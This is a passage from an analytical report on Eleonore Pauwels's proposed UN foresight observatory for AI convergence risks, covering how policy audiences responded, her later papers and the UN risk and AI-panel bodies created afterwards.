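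This view may be somewhat dated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) builds partly on earlier meetings, and its roundtable took place in June 2025, almost a year before the report appeared. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the project, though the authors state that the views are their own. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, an account of a 2025 workshop in Paris with about 25 experts, also expresses uncertainty, saying that scientists and policymakers do not fully understand how much biological harm the most advanced models could enable.

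The federation is concerned about the speed of an attack as well as new pathogens. An attacker who can work faster may leave health agencies too little time to detect an outbreak, find its source and respond. Warning systems may also be unreliable at telling a natural outbreak from a deliberate one when data is scarce or manipulated. The corrupted data in the first stage of Pauwels's scenario could therefore lead to contaminated medicines and also delay the response to an outbreak, an effect she does not spell out.

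### False messages and panic

The federation warns that disinformation may accompany other kinds of attack, as it does in the last stage of Pauwels's scenario. AI can produce large amounts of convincing text, audio and images, and attackers can use data about their audiences to tailor the messages. It is less clear how much this would add to a panic. The rumours in India that Pauwels cites do not settle the question, because she does not claim that AI produced them.

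Pauwels claims that whoever controls data can "manipulate the hearts and minds of populations", but the last stage of her scenario requires much less. The attackers would only need to frighten people for a few days, not change their settled opinions. The federation thinks false information about an attack is especially likely to influence leaders' decisions when it fits fears they already have. In the scenario, the contaminated medicines and the outbreak would already have given everyone a reason to be afraid.

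## The proposed UN foresight observatory and how policy audiences responded

Pauwels's main recommendation is a Global Foresight Observatory for AI Convergence, a network of organisations that would connect agencies that now work separately. It would also bring them together with technology companies before anything went wrong. UNU-CPR's account of Pauwels's report describes the observatory as "a constellation of key public and private sector stakeholders". A strategic foresight team inside the UN would convene its members, who would all use the same foresight method.

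### How the observatory would work

The observatory would write scenarios that suggest new strategies, identify and involve the organisations that matter for each combination of technologies, and develop responsible ways to use technology for prevention.

Cloud labs can illustrate how these tasks fit together. The UN team might begin by listing everyone involved, from lab operators and DNA suppliers to health and cybersecurity agencies. This group would then write several possible futures. In one, operators might warn each other about suspicious orders, while in another they might keep quiet to protect their business. A measure that helped in both, such as a standard check on new customers, would be a good candidate for early action. The group could also ask how the UN might use cloud labs to study an outbreak in a country with few laboratories of its own.

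The shared method matters because organisations look ahead in different ways. A software company may plan for its next product and a health ministry for the next decade, which makes their scenarios hard to combine.

### Poorer states, early warning and the social contract

Some of Pauwels's recommendations do not depend on the observatory. According to Think UN's summary, she wants states to form partnerships with countries in the Global South for "mutually beneficial transfers of data, talent, technologies and security practices". She expects the multilateral system to provide the incentives, but the summary does not specify any. Data is the most difficult item on her list because a poorer state may have little else to offer a richer partner. Unless the poorer state can set the terms, the exchange could turn into the data-predation she fears.

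In her World Economic Forum article, Pauwels asks governments and companies to build early-warning systems that detect forged data and targeted propaganda and trace their origins. She also wants states to continuously map how such deception influences public opinion, and to teach more people about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Mapping this influence requires watching what citizens say, much more than tracing a forgery does. A government could use the same system to monitor its critics, and Pauwels does not propose anyone there to oversee it.

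Pauwels's vaguest proposal is the new social contract she wants from governments. Think UN's summary does not connect it to any particular law or programme, so it is hard to tell how anyone would carry it out.

### Missing details

Neither UNU-CPR's account nor Think UN's summary specifies a budget or legal mandate for the observatory. Money is a constraint on this kind of work. According to the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention's *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019), its member states limited themselves to twelve days of meetings a year from 2018 to 2020, citing shortages of money and staff.

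The Secretary-General could perhaps start a small team under existing mandates, as he did with his technology strategy, but it could only invite others to take part. To write useful scenarios, the team would need companies to discuss unreleased products and security failures, possibly in front of competitors. Neither account explains how the team would get this information or protect it. Companies would also help write scenarios about their own products, a conflict of interest similar to the one Pauwels had warned about in health data.

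The accounts also give the observatory no power over states. It could warn a government about a dangerous laboratory but could not inspect the site or require a response. If a scenario reflected badly on a powerful member state, the UN team would have to decide whether to publish it, and neither account includes a rule for that decision.

### Publicity, and a hearing in Geneva

Much of the early attention came from people connected with the report. The centre held a launch event, but the event page, United Nations University's *A New Geopolitics of Converging Risks*, lists no speakers and records no discussion. Pauwels herself wrote the World Economic Forum article, which doesn't name the observatory and mentions only her work to help the UN "develop better foresight capacities". Think UN, an outside blog, repeated UNU-CPR's description of the observatory almost word for word and offered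 no criticism.

There seems to be no detailed critical review of the report, and no known UN decision adopts the observatory. The best-documented use of Pauwels's ideas came three months after publication. On 31 July 2019 she spoke in Geneva at a meeting of experts under the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, and 96 national delegations attended the meeting. The chair, Yury Nikolaichik of Belarus, had invited her as one of three independent experts, and the official record lists her under the Wilson Center. She spoke "without prejudice to the positions of the States Parties", so the invitation was not an endorsement.

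Nikolaichik moved her session to the start of the meeting so delegates would hear the latest developments first. According to BWPP's *MX2* (2019), a daily report by a network that follows the convention, three presentations and detailed questions about them took up most of the morning. The Trench's *Blog 2*, a student's account of the same session, also describes several rounds of questions. Fourteen states joined the discussion, including China, India, Iran and the United States.

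Participants in the session stressed that convergence "can mean much more than just overlap", because some combinations of biology and computing produce hybrid systems that do not fit the usual categories. This is close to Pauwels's argument, but BWPP combined the points made by speakers and delegates, so the remark may not be hers. The slides for her talk, *Cyber-AI-Bio Convergence*, do not mention the observatory. They sort the dangers into biosecurity, cybersecurity and cyber-biosecurity (the protection of biological data, laboratories and production from digital attack).

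In his summary of the meeting, Nikolaichik reported broad support for a regular review of science and technology under the convention. Delegates wanted the review to draw on experts from many fields and regions, and some also wanted it to look ahead for new developments. This resembles the observatory, but states had been discussing such a review since 2011. The BWC Meeting of Experts also noted that the chair's summary "had not been agreed and had no status".

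According to the summary, delegates said that a technology's dual-use nature should not become a pretext for restricting scientific exchange, especially with developing countries. The observatory would probably face the same objection, because those countries could see a UN list of dangerous combinations as a first step towards export controls. Pauwels's plan to share technology and talent with them might ease that suspicion, if richer states agreed to it.

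### Citations and echoes

Scholars also took up Pauwels's account of the risks. In 2020, three specialists introducing a journal's special issue on health security cited the report and Dunlap and Pauwels's earlier paper on the convergence of genomics with AI, and on the danger that malicious software could contaminate vaccines or falsify genetic data. They did not discuss the observatory.

They were also more cautious in their claims about attackers, finding relatively little evidence that terrorists had been interested in biological weapons and noting that most prefer weapons that are easy to get and known to work. One of the three, like Pauwels, had written a background paper for SIPRI's study of biotechnology, so the citation came from a fairly small circle of specialists.

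In June 2020, the World Economic Forum's *What's needed to prevent cyberbiosecurity threats and protect vulnerable countries* made a proposal similar to hers, for a panel of leaders from government, business and technology to conduct "combined foresight analyses across technological domains". Pauwels had used the same phrase in her article a year earlier, so the proposal is weak evidence that anyone had reached the same conclusion independently.

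### Pauwels's later papers

Pauwels later became a senior fellow at the Global Center on Cooperative Security, according to the Social Science Research Council, and testified to the US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in 2021. In the 2019 report and articles, she had mostly asked how the UN could protect others from AI convergence, but in the Global Center's 2020 brief on conflict prevention, she also examined the risks of the UN's own use of these technologies.

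By then UN peace operations were using drones, satellites and ground sensors. Pauwels (2020) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Capture Technologies in Violence and Conflict Prevention* that the UN was "not set up to address" the spread of such technology among companies and violent groups. Even ordinary messages between a mediator and an armed group leave records of who contacted whom and when. Someone could combine these into a "shadow profile" that predicts how a person will behave, so a tool meant to help peace talks could expose the people taking part.

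In the brief, Pauwels also corrected her earlier confidence in emotion-recognition software, accepting that it "lacks scientific validity". She was still worried because companies were developing it anyway for uses such as recruitment and policing.

Elsewhere in the brief, Pauwels wrote that parts of the UN already seemed to suffer from "sensory overload" and could not sort through all the information they received. She wanted the UN to close the gap between warning and response, but an observatory would produce more warnings, which would help only if someone had the time and authority to act on them.

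Four years later, she returned to deception and biotechnology in *Preparing for Next-Generation Information Warfare with Generative AI* (Pauwels 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Drawing on interviews with technical and legal experts, she argued that generative AI lets more people create disinformation and tailor it to their targets. She also thought it was beginning to spread expert knowledge of fields such as biotechnology, including knowledge normally learned through practice. If so, it would weaken one of the main barriers that SIPRI had identified in 2019.

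In this paper she could point to governments that had spread false stories about disease. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Russian media published misleading claims about the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines while promoting Russia's Sputnik V. Chinese state media also cast doubt on Western vaccines, and Iranian media suggested that the virus was an American weapon. These campaigns make the last stage of her 2019 scenario more believable. But state media and proxy websites could run them without contaminating medicine or releasing an organism, so they are not evidence for the combined attack.

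The paper adds a scenario, set during a long armed conflict, in which attackers use biotechnology and AI-led disinformation to undermine the authorities and frighten civilians. Pauwels now also proposes closer cooperation between civilian and military bodies. She examines gaps in the international law that protects civilians, which foresight alone cannot close.

### What the UN built later

The UN has since created bodies and publications that do parts of the observatory's work. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), his programme for the UN's future, Guterres called for a regular "Strategic Foresight and Global Risk Report" (quoted in Mindplex's *The United Nations and our uncertain future*) and proposed a futures laboratory. The Millennium Project, an international futures-research group, suggested in its *UN Foresight Elements report* (2022) that this laboratory could be "a place where public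 and private foresight collaboration occurs". This suggestion is the closest match to Pauwels's network, but it came from outside the UN.

The United Nations (2024) traces the concept of its first Global Risk Report to *Our Common Agenda*. The UN released the risk report in July 2025, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute. A month later, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its resolution 79/325 gave the panel a strictly scientific, non-political mandate, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had already proposed a scientific panel in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*. No known document connects the Global Risk Report or the panel to Pauwels's observatory.

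| | Observatory, as proposed | Global Risk Report | Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | A UN team, public bodies and companies | UN staff and over 1,100 survey respondents in 136 countries | Independent experts |
| **Subject** | AI combined with other technologies | 28 global risks | AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks |
| **Method** | Scenarios under a shared method | Opinion survey, then four scenarios | Assessment of scientific evidence |
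| **Purpose** | Strategies for prevention | Priorities for international cooperation | Shared evidence for governments |

To prepare the Global Risk Report, UN staff reviewed more than 40 studies and reduced a list of over 100 risks to 28. Respondents from governments, business, universities and civil society judged how likely and severe each risk was, how the risks affected one another, and how well international institutions had prepared for them. They ranked AI and other "frontier" technologies only 17th in importance. But 42% expected serious harm from these technologies between 2025 and 2031, a higher share than for any other risk in that period. These figures measure opinion and cannot show how large the danger is.

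The four scenarios come closer to Pauwels's approach. According to the UN's *Scenario methodology note*, each combines one prominent risk, such as a pandemic or a cybersecurity failure, with others that respondents considered closely connected to it. The UN therefore studies how one crisis can lead to another. But the survey treats AI and other frontier technologies as a single risk, so it cannot show what happens when people combine AI with, say, gene editing.

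Survey respondents also thought international institutions were better at identifying risks than at reducing them or limiting the damage, which suggests that the larger problem is a failure to act. But they rated institutions well below the average at identifying AI risks. This supports Pauwels's view that the UN is bad at anticipating new technology, though more foresight would not solve the problem of inaction.

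With the Global Risk Report, Guterres promised a task team on disinformation. The team resembles part of Pauwels's early-warning proposal, but it will focus more narrowly on how false information affects the UN's own work. IISD also lists a commitment to publish a second Global Risk Report by December 2026.

The scientific panel published its first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July 2026. At the launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait", according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026). The panel will issue regular assessments and shorter briefs on particular subjects, according to the UN's page for the report. Its independence avoids the conflict of interest that companies would bring to an observatory. But a panel that assesses evidence has little to work with when an attack has never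 happened, and scenarios are more useful in those cases.

Pauwels took part in one later UN foresight exercise. At Guterres's request, the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters spent two years studying how science and technology could affect international security by 2045. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2025) lists her among eight outside specialists who gave presentations. The board examined AI, biotechnology and six other fields, and considered how new technologies interact with existing weapons. It also raised concerns about data poisoning in military systems, and said that the UN should bring together governments, companies, researchers and civil society. All of this is close to what Pauwels had recommended in 2019, but many others held similar views by 2025, and her presence on the list of speakers does not show that she influenced the board.
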